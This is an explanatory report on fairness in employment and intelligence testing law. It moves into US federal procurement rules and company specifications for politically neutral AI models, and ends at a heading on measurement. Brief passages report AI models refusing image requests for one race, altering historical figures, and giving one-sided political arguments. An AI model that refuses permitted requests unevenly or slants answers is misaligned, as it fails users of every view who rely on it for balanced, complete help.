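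The history of the Stanford-Binet gave him some support. When boys and girls had scored differently on it, its developers had changed the questions to bring the averages together, but they had made no such effort for Black and white children. This showed that average scores depend partly on which questions developers choose, but not that the gap between Black and white children came from bad questions.

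Peckham's other, stronger ground was that the state had never validated the tests for placing children in these classes. He reasoned that an employer may reject an applicant because a test predicts poor work, but a school's job is to improve the performance that the test predicts. This objection would hold even if the test met Cleary's definition perfectly. He banned the use of IQ tests to place Black children in these classes and also found that the state had intended to segregate.

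Nine months later, in July 1980, another federal judge, John Grady, decided *PASE v. Hannon*, a similar case brought in Chicago by Parents in Action on Special Education. Black children were about 62% of the city's students and 82% of those in its classes for the "educable mentally handicapped". The tests were again the Stanford-Binet and Wechsler, and some of the same experts testified.

Grady did not trust the experts on either side. He thought nobody could judge the tests without examining the questions, and he criticized Peckham for not having done so. He went through the questions one at a time and printed them with their correct answers in his opinion, though test publishers normally keep both confidential. He found eight questions on the Wechsler tests and one on the Stanford-Binet biased or suspect. One asked the color of rubies, and another asked what a child should do if a much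 smaller child starts a fight.

The judge ruled for the schools. He thought nine questions were too few to put a child in the wrong class, particularly since teachers, psychologists and a staff conference also had to consider each case. He thought poverty and a lack of early intellectual stimulation were more likely causes of the low scores.

Grady's method was essentially a sensitivity review with only one reviewer. Researchers had already shown how unreliable such reviews could be. In a 1979 study of the Wechsler test, the psychologist Frank Miele found that the question about the smaller child, which critics often cited as their best example of bias, was relatively easier for Black children than for white children. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, so some questions that seemed harmless to Grady may have been unusually hard for Black children.

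The judges also differed over who should lose if the evidence was unclear. Peckham started from the unequal placements and required the state to justify the tests, as in *Griggs*. Grady asked whether the plaintiffs had shown that the tests were biased. A judge in Chicago who followed Peckham's approach could well have ruled for the parents without finding any biased questions.

An appeals court upheld Peckham's ruling in 1984 because California had violated federal statutes, but it rejected his finding of intentional discrimination under the Constitution. In 1986, with the parties' agreement, Peckham extended the ban to IQ testing of Black students for any special education purpose. Some Black parents who wanted their children tested for learning disabilities then sued, because schools refused to give their children a test that white children could take. Peckham lifted the extension in 1992.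 California schools have since found other ways to assess children. The state's Department of Education tells districts that they don't need an IQ test to identify a learning disability, and may instead consider how a student responds to extra teaching.

### One raw score, three percentiles

The US Employment Service, a federal agency, refers job seekers to employers through state offices. Since the 1940s it had used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), 12 short tests of abilities such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and finger dexterity. Around 1980 John Hunter, the psychologist who with Frank Schmidt had described the three ethical positions on selection, reanalyzed hundreds of validation studies of the GATB for the agency. He concluded that it predicted performance in essentially every job in the American economy. If he was right, offices could test everyone and refer the highest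 scorers, and employers would get more productive workers.

But ranking everyone on one list would have sent employers few Black and Hispanic applicants, and many of those employers would have broken the four-fifths rule. To avoid this, the agency began using within-group scoring in 1981. It converted each raw score into a percentile within one of three groups: Black applicants, Hispanic applicants, and everyone else, including whites and Asians.

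Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the average is half a standard deviation lower for Hispanic applicants than for the third group, and a full standard deviation lower for Black applicants. Three people with the same raw score, equal to the third group's average, would then get these percentiles:

| Group used for comparison | Average, relative to the shared raw score | Reported percentile |
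|---|---|---|
| White, Asian and other | Equal | 50 |
| Hispanic | Half a standard deviation lower | 69 |
| Black | One standard deviation lower | 84 |

An office that referred everyone above the 50th percentile would refer half of each group. On a single list with the same cutoff, it would refer 50% of the third group, 31% of Hispanic applicants and 16% of Black applicants. Within-group scoring therefore equalized selection rates while still choosing the highest scorers in each group. The practice spread to offices in most states. Many applicants and employers didn't know that the percentiles were calculated separately for each group.

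In 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, told the agency that the practice was intentional racial discrimination and asked it to stop. The departments of Labor and Justice agreed to let the National Academy of Sciences study the matter first. The academy's panel, led by the statistician John Hartigan, published its report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, in 1989.

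The panel found that the GATB was useful, but a weaker predictor than Hunter had estimated. Its scores correlated with job performance at about 0.3 after statistical corrections. The panel did not find that the scores underpredicted how well Black workers would perform, so the test was not biased against them in Cleary's sense. The panel nevertheless recommended that the agency continue to adjust scores by group.

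The panel's reason was that a weak test makes more mistakes about good workers in the lower-scoring group. Suppose scores and job performance follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3, the same regression line fits two groups, and their average scores are one standard deviation apart. Their average performance then differs by only 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose also that an office refers everyone who scores above the higher-scoring group's average. Among workers who would perform equally well, at the higher-scoring group's average, the office refers 50% of those from that group and 17% of those from the lower-scoring group.

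If the office instead refers the top half of each group, the 17% rises to 54%. Within-group scoring therefore gives equally good workers nearly equal chances. The panel had reached this principle, which underlies Cole's rule, from evidence about a real test. It also considered a slightly smaller adjustment that would make the chances exactly equal. To avoid misleading employers, it proposed that the agency report both the within-group percentile and an estimate of the applicant's chance of performing above average.

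Critics compared people with equal scores instead of people with equal performance. In the same example, an applicant at the 50th percentile of the higher-scoring group has a 50% chance of performing better than that group's average, while an applicant at the 50th percentile of the lower-scoring group has a 38% chance of exceeding that same average. Treating these two applicants as equal violates both Guion's definition and Einhorn and Bass's.

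The critics, among them the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, also denied that the test's errors had anything to do with race. A good worker who tests badly loses out whether he is white or Black, and within-group scoring helps him much less if he is white. This is the best argument against the panel's recommendation, though the panel could answer that the errors still fall more heavily on one group. Both points are accurate, but because this test predicts performance poorly, employers lose less expected performance when its scores are adjusted than they would with a good test.

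### Congress bans the adjustment

Many people first learned of the practice from the report. In 1990 the Labor Department proposed suspending use of the GATB for referrals. Newspaper columnists, who usually called the practice "race-norming", printed examples of identical raw scores that became very different percentiles. Congress was already fighting over a civil rights bill that opponents called a quota bill and President George H. W. Bush had vetoed in 1990. Within-group scoring gave opponents an easily understood example, and few of the bill's supporters wanted to defend the practice.

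The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter" the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Senate passed the Act 93 to 5 and the House 381 to 38. In Hunter and Schmidt's terms, Congress adopted qualified individualism for test scores. It ruled out the separate cutoffs that Thorndike's and Cole's rules often require, and that Einhorn and Bass would use when the regression lines differ.

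The same Act strengthened disparate-impact claims. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about salmon canneries in Alaska, the Supreme Court had made them harder to win. It required workers to identify the specific practice that caused a gap, and left them with the burden of persuading the court that the practice was unjustified. Congress kept the first requirement and reversed the second. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, a claim now has three steps:

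1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

So an employer with a large gap between groups has to justify the test or replace it, and can't adjust the scores instead. Some employers turned to banding, which treats scores within a few points of each other as tied because the test isn't reliable enough to separate them. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted banding in a case about Chicago firefighters, reasoning that it resembled giving letter grades.

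Within-group scoring lasted about a decade while only specialists argued about it. Once it became a public issue, the statistical case for it hardly mattered, and Congress banned the agency's method along with every other adjustment of employment test scores by race or sex. The Golden Rule settlement also met more resistance once legislators tried to copy it, but ending it didn't require a statute because it was a contract about Illinois insurance exams.

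The same scoring method later caused a scandal in professional football, this time because it hurt Black people. The National Football League had agreed to pay retired players with dementia, and doctors often judged a player's decline by comparing his scores with norms for his own race. Because the norms for Black men were lower, a Black player had to score lower than a white player to qualify for the same payment. Two Black former players sued in 2020, and after months of press coverage, the league agreed in 2021 to stop using race-based norms. The adjustment also had a technical rationale here, since clinicians used it to avoid diagnosing healthy Black patients with dementia, but few people were willing to defend it once they saw how it affected the payments.

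### The New Haven firefighters

Employers now had reason to fear lawsuits over both disparate impact, which is about unequal results, and disparate treatment, which is about treating people differently because of their race. They faced a dilemma when the obvious way to avoid disparate impact was to commit disparate treatment.

The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, faced this problem in 2003, when it gave exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain.

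| Exam and group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58% |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 38% |

The pass rates for Black and Hispanic candidates were all less than 60% of the white rate, well short of four-fifths. The gap was even larger among the top scorers, who were the only candidates eligible for the open positions, and none of them was Black. After heated public hearings, the city discarded the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed sued the city.

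In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had thrown out the results because too many of the top scorers were white, which was disparate treatment. An employer could do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The gap in pass rates was enough to begin such a case, but winning it would also require showing that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative. Kennedy found no good evidence of either.

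He also drew on the 1991 ban, reasoning that if an employer can't rescore a test because of the candidates' race, it certainly can't throw out the whole test for that reason.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, thought the city had good reason to doubt the exams. An old union contract set the written part at 60% of the score and the oral part at 40%, and the city had never studied whether this split identified the best officers. Nearby Bridgeport gave more weight to the oral part and had more Black and Hispanic officers. If she was right, the candidates' ranking depended partly on weights that nobody had chosen for their accuracy.

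The majority still let employers consider race before giving a test, when deciding how to design it so that people of every race had a fair opportunity. In practice, a city could revise its weights while planning the exam, but once candidates had prepared for it and taken it, they had a legitimate expectation that the city would use the results.

The Court avoided the constitutional question. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing only for himself, predicted that it would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law was compatible with equal protection, since the law pressured employers to act on the basis of race.

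### The federal government turns against disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of ending the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." It required federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and the attorney general to start repealing those issued under Title VI. By the end of September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, was closing complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

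An executive order can't repeal a statute, so its effect on a rule depends on whether the rule comes from one. Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money, contains no disparate-impact provision. Agencies had added that standard in regulations, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its own. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's summary, the department reasoned that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination and gives agencies no power to forbid unintentional effects. In *Larry P.*, Peckham had relied partly on an effects test under Title VI. Parents who brought a similar case now could not use one, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under these regulations. They would have to rely on disability and special education law.

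Title VII is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of those provisions was unconstitutional. It argued that almost every hiring practice has unequal results for some group, so employers who fear liability will adjust their decisions to even out the results. The Justice Department said in summary that the Guidelines had "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination."

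The opinion leaves disparate-impact claims in place but makes them very hard to win. It treats aptitude tests, SAT scores and similar requirements as job-related unless shown otherwise, and an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A worker must prove that the specific practice caused the gap between groups and offer an alternative that works equally well and costs no more. On this reading, a statistical gap matters only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

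Suppose an employer uses an aptitude test that leads it to hire 60% of one group and 20% of another, and has never checked whether high scorers do the job any better. The Guidelines would require the employer to produce a validation study. Under the 2026 opinion, it could instead point out that employers commonly use aptitude tests for such jobs, and a rejected applicant who sued would probably lose. Duke Power probably would not lose on this standard alone, because general intelligence is plausibly useful in many jobs. The Office of Legal Counsel defends *Griggs* itself by emphasizing signs of intent to discriminate that the trial court had discounted, including segregated jobs and a test that began on the day Title VII took effect.

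Other agencies acted on the opinion within months. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. Its director, Scott Kupor, defended the change, saying that federal hiring should depend on merit and the ability to do the job. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the rule took effect on July 31 and predicts little practical effect on private employers. The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. It argued that such cases exceeded its authority and effectively forced companies to make decisions based on race.

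The EEOC has moved more slowly on the Guidelines. It asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the commission planned to finish in November 2026, that the change would take effect in January 2027, and that the decision would not bind other agencies. The commission had not issued a final rule by early December.

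Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* describes a published response from former leaders of federal civil rights agencies. They object that the Office of Legal Counsel relied on Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and ignored the majority, which had already explained how employers could obey both parts of Title VII. The objection is partly right, because the majority reconciled the two parts under statutory law but expressly left the constitutional question open.

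The statute itself provides a better objection. Congress stated in 1991 that "business necessity" and "job related" were to mean what they had meant before *Wards Cove*. Even *Wards Cove* had required a challenged practice to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way." The Office of Legal Counsel asks only that the practice be rational, convenient or helpful, a lower standard than the one Congress was trying to raise.

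The opinion would also limit the planning that *Ricci* allowed. It describes even race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. If a city gives more weight to an oral exam because it hopes to promote more Black officers, that could be unlawful even if it sets the weights a year before anyone takes the exam. A city could keep arbitrary weights it inherited, like those in the union contract Ginsburg discussed, but would take a legal risk if it tried to correct their racial effect.

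Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening device should have to measure what the job requires, whether a person or a machine does the scoring. Employers now screen applicants with AI systems that can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. Looking for intent is of little use in such a case, because the employer may have had none. Federal contracts for AI models raise the same choice between intent and effect.

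Employers can't safely ignore disparate impact in the meantime, because Title VII still contains the 1991 provisions and workers can sue under them with or without the EEOC's support. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises companies to keep monitoring their selection rates. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't bind the courts, so judges will have to decide how much evidence an employer needs to show that a test is job-related. If the Guidelines disappear, judges will have to decide this without the detailed standards that courts and employers have used since 1978.

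## What do current rules and company specifications require of an unbiased AI model?

Like civil-rights law on employment tests, the federal rules for AI models cover both intent and results, sometimes in a single sentence. The rules began with Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, and agencies have since turned it into contract clauses that differ from one another. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have also published standards for how their models should handle politics.

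### Two principles in the executive order

The executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Its opening section gives examples of what it is meant to prevent. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races.

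*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the order's two conditions for federal agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies.

The first condition, truth-seeking, applies when a user wants facts or analysis, but not when a user wants, for example, a campaign speech. The model must be truthful, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity," and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Because the condition concerns the model's answers, an official could check it without knowing how the company built the model.

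The second condition, ideological neutrality, has two sentences. The first requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas." The word "neutral" describes a product, but "manipulate" suggests that somebody acted on purpose. Under the next sentence, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

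That exception is wide. A developer could instruct its model to favor free trade and arguably still comply with the second sentence by publishing the instruction where every user can find it, although nobody would call the model neutral. Hiding the same instruction would violate the second sentence.

The order originally named one dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes its wording, in which "ideological dogmas" is followed by "such as DEI." The order's opening section includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism in DEI. An analyst at the Labor Department might ask a model what psychologists have found about unconscious bias in hiring. Truth-seeking requires an accurate summary, including the doubts other researchers have raised. An official who read the neutrality condition strictly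 might object to the model using the concept at all. The better reading is that the exception applies because the analyst asked about the concept, but a vendor can't be sure that every agency will agree.

### Disclosure without a pass mark

Vought's memorandum, known as M-26-04, came out on December 11, 2025. It leaves out "such as DEI." Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles. At a minimum, an agency must request four things from anyone selling it a language model:

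- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles

Most vendors already had all four. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also request the hidden instructions the model receives before each user's question, the kinds of output safety filters block, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. It can also request the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and the memorandum gives paired prompts on political topics as an example. Agencies should avoid requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

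Memorandum M-26-04 sets no score that separates a neutral model from a biased one. Two agencies could receive the same test results from the same vendor and reach opposite conclusions while both comply with it. The four-fifths rule for hiring and the 15-point limit in the Golden Rule settlement were crude, but an employer or test developer could calculate whether it had met them.

The order directed OMB to allow for technical limits, to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors be open about ideological judgments by disclosing instructions, specifications or evaluations. Vendors therefore don't have to prove that their models are absolutely neutral. But disclosure only helps if someone at the agency reads the documents and can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

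The memorandum defines the consequences of a violation more clearly than it defines the standard. Agencies should make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment," and can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

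### How GSA's clause shrank

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use to buy goods and services, so its standard terms apply to many vendors. In 2026 it published three versions of a clause on AI.

The first was GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft dated February and released in March. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed both principles. It kept the order's example, spelled out as "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion," and the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments, but left out the exception for judgments a user had prompted. It also barred systems from refusing to produce an output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies," which would have affected a company that told its model to stay out of political arguments.

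The government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and did not have to reveal them. If an agency ended a contract because the contractor had violated the principles, the contractor would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system.

Industry objected strongly to the proposed clause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and invited comments until August 3 (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The revision was in some ways stricter on neutrality. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the new draft dropped the DEI example and barred manipulation in favor of ideological dogma in general.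 The draft also listed ways bias could enter a model's answers, such as the choice of training data, further training, hidden instructions and the documents the model looks up while answering. The government would now have to disclose its benchmarks, but only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor.

GSA dropped most of the neutrality language after receiving more than 75 comments. It issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect without formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and prioritize accuracy, scientific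 inquiry and objectivity.

The same sentence also requires acknowledging uncertainty where information is incomplete. GSA presumably meant that the model should do this, but as Will quotes the sentence, its grammatical subject is still the contractor, so a literal reader could conclude that the company has to.

The government kept its right to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government." It may also suspend use of a model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor fixed the problem. But a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system is now capped at 25% of the affected order.

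A contractor no longer promises that its model will be ideologically neutral, but the government can still test the model for ideology and stop using it. The clause still lets the government request documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*), even though the list of principles is gone.

The clause took effect on October 19. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, and overrides conflicting terms of service. A formal rulemaking is to follow, so the wording may change again.

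### Other agencies kept the principles

A vendor that sells to several agencies can face several definitions of neutrality. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued its own clause in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The clause defines ideological neutrality to mean that a system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. A user can still request a particular perspective.

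This is the most testable of the federal definitions, though even it sets no numerical threshold for "systematically." The department requires contractors to evaluate their systems for systematic bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and to verify every year that the systems still comply. If the department finds a material violation, the contractor gets a period to correct it at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or terminate the contract.

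The definition would also count a truthful model as biased, because "The Earth is flat" is a viewpoint and a truthful model always disfavors it. The department's clause separately requires factual, accurate outputs, and any sensible official would put accuracy first in this case. But the clause doesn't rank the two requirements, and the choice would be harder for a question like whether immigration lowers wages, on which economists disagree and both parties have firm views.

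The Pentagon also kept the principles. Its memorandum of October 20, 2026, signed by the purchasing official John Tenaglia, came one day after GSA's weaker clause took effect. According to Harper, Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied three templates: one to help the office that needs the AI choose how much transparency to require, one with instructions for bidders on what to submit, and one with contract terms. Each part of the military can adapt the wording to a purchase's context and risk, so the definition could vary even within the Pentagon.

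### Intent, effort and outputs

Some of these phrases set a standard for the developer's intent, and others set one for the model's output. GSA's final clause sets a standard for the contractor's effort.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What an official would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "truthful in responding to user prompts" | Order, M-26-04, GSA's first draft | Outputs |
| "do not manipulate responses" | Order, M-26-04 | Outputs, and probably intent |
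| "intentionally encode" | Order, M-26-04, GSA's first draft | Intent |
| "will not systematically favor or disfavor" | Energy Department | Outputs |
| "do not intentionally embed partisan framing" | Energy Department | Intent |
| "reasonable efforts" | GSA's final clause | Effort |
| "unsolicited ideological content" | GSA's first draft and final clause | Outputs |

Suppose an official asks a model, in neutral words, whether Congress should raise the minimum wage. The model usually gives three good arguments for an increase and one against, although equally good arguments exist on both sides. The company didn't intentionally encode this pattern, which came from the model's training text. It has still violated the Energy Department's clause, because the model's default answers favor one side. Under GSA's final clause, the contractor may have done all it promised, since each argument is accurate,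 but the government could decide that the answers contain unsolicited ideological content and stop using the model.

In a different case, a manager secretly tells the people who rate a model's answers to mark down jokes about one party's politicians. The manager has intentionally encoded a partisan judgment, but an agency that uses the model only to summarize maintenance reports would never see the effect.

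An agency would need tests to find the first problem and internal documents to find the second. M-26-04 lets it request both, but both are in the optional tier. The memorandum's examples of documents include hidden instructions to the model, but not instructions to human raters.

The Energy Department's clause is in some tension with the administration's position on employment tests. In May 2026 the department made AI vendors responsible for political slants they didn't intend, so a vendor can't defend itself by showing that a slant was unintentional. A month later, the Office of Legal Counsel argued for sharply limiting employers' liability for unequal results they didn't intend. The two positions can be reconciled, because a buyer may demand more from a product than the law requires of an employer.

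### Objections from vendors

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made the most detailed case against the June draft. Its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) argued that "nonpartisan" and "neutral" are too vague for engineers to turn into technical measures, and that no measure could stop every user from prompting a model to give a slanted answer. BSA wanted GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts, which is close to what GSA eventually did.

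BSA also objected to the undisclosed benchmarks, since companies can't build a product to a specification they haven't seen. GSA has a good reason to keep its questions confidential, as test publishers do, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on those questions alone. But students who take the SAT know which skills it covers and how the College Board will score it. GSA could likewise publish its definition of bias and its scoring rules without publishing the questions.

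BSA also found a contradiction in the draft. Contractors had to detect and reduce bias, but the neutrality principle seemed to forbid them from filtering outputs. A company that discovered the minimum-wage problem would correct it by deliberately training the model toward different political answers. BSA overstates the conflict, because removing a slant is different from adding a partisan judgment. Still, the company has to decide what a balanced answer looks like, and an official who disagreed could call that decision ideological.

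Many contractors don't build the models they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that such contractors cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, a data analytics company that offers other developers' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how someone else's model behaves, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. This is a strong objection to requiring a guarantee but a weaker one to requiring tests, because a reseller can run test questions on a model as easily as anyone else.

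The possible penalties explain some of the alarm. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly misstates its compliance with a material term can owe three times the government's losses. BSA thought it inappropriate to impose this liability over a standard that nobody could define. The word "knowingly" gives honest vendors some protection, since it's hard to knowingly misstate compliance with an unclear standard. But few companies would want to make that argument in court.

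All these commenters had an interest in lighter obligations. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had less at stake but reached a similar conclusion. She told Will that GSA's retreat reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually."

### Free speech and the government as a customer

Civil liberties groups worry more about who will decide what counts as ideology. In Will's article on reactions to the final clause, Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears officials could label content they dislike as ideological and then refuse to work with the company behind it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the final clause still left a little room for an official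 "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor," though much less than earlier drafts.

The administration's best answer is that the government is a customer. A private company can specify that its customer-service chatbot must not promote a political party, and an agency that answers questions from people of every political persuasion has an even better reason to do so. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. Vought presents the principles as a way to increase public trust, and taxpayers could reasonably object to paying for a chatbot that lectured them.

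The argument is strongest for a chatbot that the government configures for its own use. It is weaker if a company serves the public and the government with the same model, because changing the model to win a contract would change the answers everyone gets. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required organizations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting AIDS, because the condition went beyond the funded program. A developer could make a similar argument, though a purchase differs from a grant. The developer could also avoid the issue by giving agencies a separately configured version.

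The order's language also weakens the claim of neutrality. A rule against political slant in any direction didn't need "woke" in its title or DEI as its only example of dogma. OMB and GSA later removed the DEI example, which made the rule fairer on paper, but the agencies that enforce it still report to the president who signed the original order.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic define neutrality

Developers had to define neutrality for their own purposes, because they train models to meet the definition. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and counts five things as bias:

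1. dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts
2. repeating and intensifying the political stance in the user's question
3. presenting a political opinion as the model's own
4. emphasizing one side where there are several legitimate viewpoints and the user hasn't requested only one
5. refusing a political request without a valid reason

All five parts of OpenAI's definition concern a model's outputs, so a company that applied it to its own model could find bias that nobody intended. The definition also covers behavior that the executive order doesn't mention. For example, a model that escalated every user's anger, liberal or conservative, would favor neither party but would still be biased under the definition.

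None of the five is factual accuracy, which OpenAI covers in its Model Spec, a public specification of how its models should behave. The 2025 versions have a chapter on seeking the truth together with the user. By default, the model should have no agenda and should describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly, without giving poorly supported claims the same weight as well-supported ones. If a user asks for the case for one position, the model should generally make it, wherever that position falls on the political spectrum.

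Two of the five definitions depend on OpenAI's own judgment. One requires deciding which viewpoints are "legitimate," and the other counts a refusal as bias only if the Model Spec doesn't justify it. If OpenAI wrote a rule against discussing some political subject, its model could refuse every question about it without being biased under the refusal definition.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution compares Claude to judges, civil servants and others who serve a public with deep political disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms instead of loaded ones, and generally keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognize. Claude should withhold its opinions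 mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

The definitions emphasize different things:

| | Model's own opinions | One-sided requests | Facts | Disputed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and M-26-04 | Allowed if the user prompts them | Allowed | Must be truthful | Acknowledge uncertainty |
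| Energy Department | None favored by default | Allowed | Must be grounded and accurate | Favor no viewpoint by default |
| GSA's final clause | Government may test for unsolicited ones | No specific rule | Reasonable efforts at accuracy | Acknowledge uncertainty |
| OpenAI | Count as bias | Generally fulfilled | In the Model Spec, outside the five kinds of bias | Cover the legitimate viewpoints |
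| Anthropic | Generally withheld on hot-button issues | Strongest case for each side | State plainly where evidence is clear | Balanced information |

The companies are stricter than the government when a user asks a model directly whether abortion should be legal. The order's ban on encoded judgments doesn't stop the model from giving a judgment that the user has prompted. OpenAI would count an answer in the model's own voice as bias, and Anthropic would generally want Claude to discuss the arguments without taking a side.

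The definitions also differ over refusals. A model that declined to write any speech about gun control, for or against, would treat both parties the same and express no opinion. The order's two principles don't clearly forbid this. OpenAI would count it as bias unless the Model Spec gave a reason for refusing. Anthropic's constitution also favors writing both speeches, and to the same standard, which a test for even-handedness would check.

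OpenAI and Anthropic agree more closely on false balance. Neither wants a model to treat a well-established fact as one opinion among several. But both need a way to tell an open question from a settled one. Suppose a user asks whether voter identification laws reduce turnout. One reviewer might consider the research clear enough for a direct answer, while another might want the model to present both sides. A model could follow either company's specification and still seem biased to one of them.

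A company specification isn't a contract, and the company can revise it at any time. It can still matter in a federal purchase because the order lets vendors disclose specifications to show that they are open about ideological judgments. An agency could then compare the model's behavior with the company's own definition of neutrality. The Energy Department requires advance notice of model changes likely to affect neutrality, while GSA requires notice within seven days of a change that materially increases bias.

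## How is the political neutrality of AI models measured, and why do the measures disagree?

To check a model against a definition of neutrality, an auditor must decide what to ask, who judges the answers and what a neutral answer looks like. Auditors have made these decisions so differently that their results can seem to contradict each other. In June 2026 the Washington Post found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to political questions. In October Anthropic reported that three newer Claude models were 99% even-handed. The newer models may be more neutral, but the two tests also measure different behavior.

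### Questionnaires written for people

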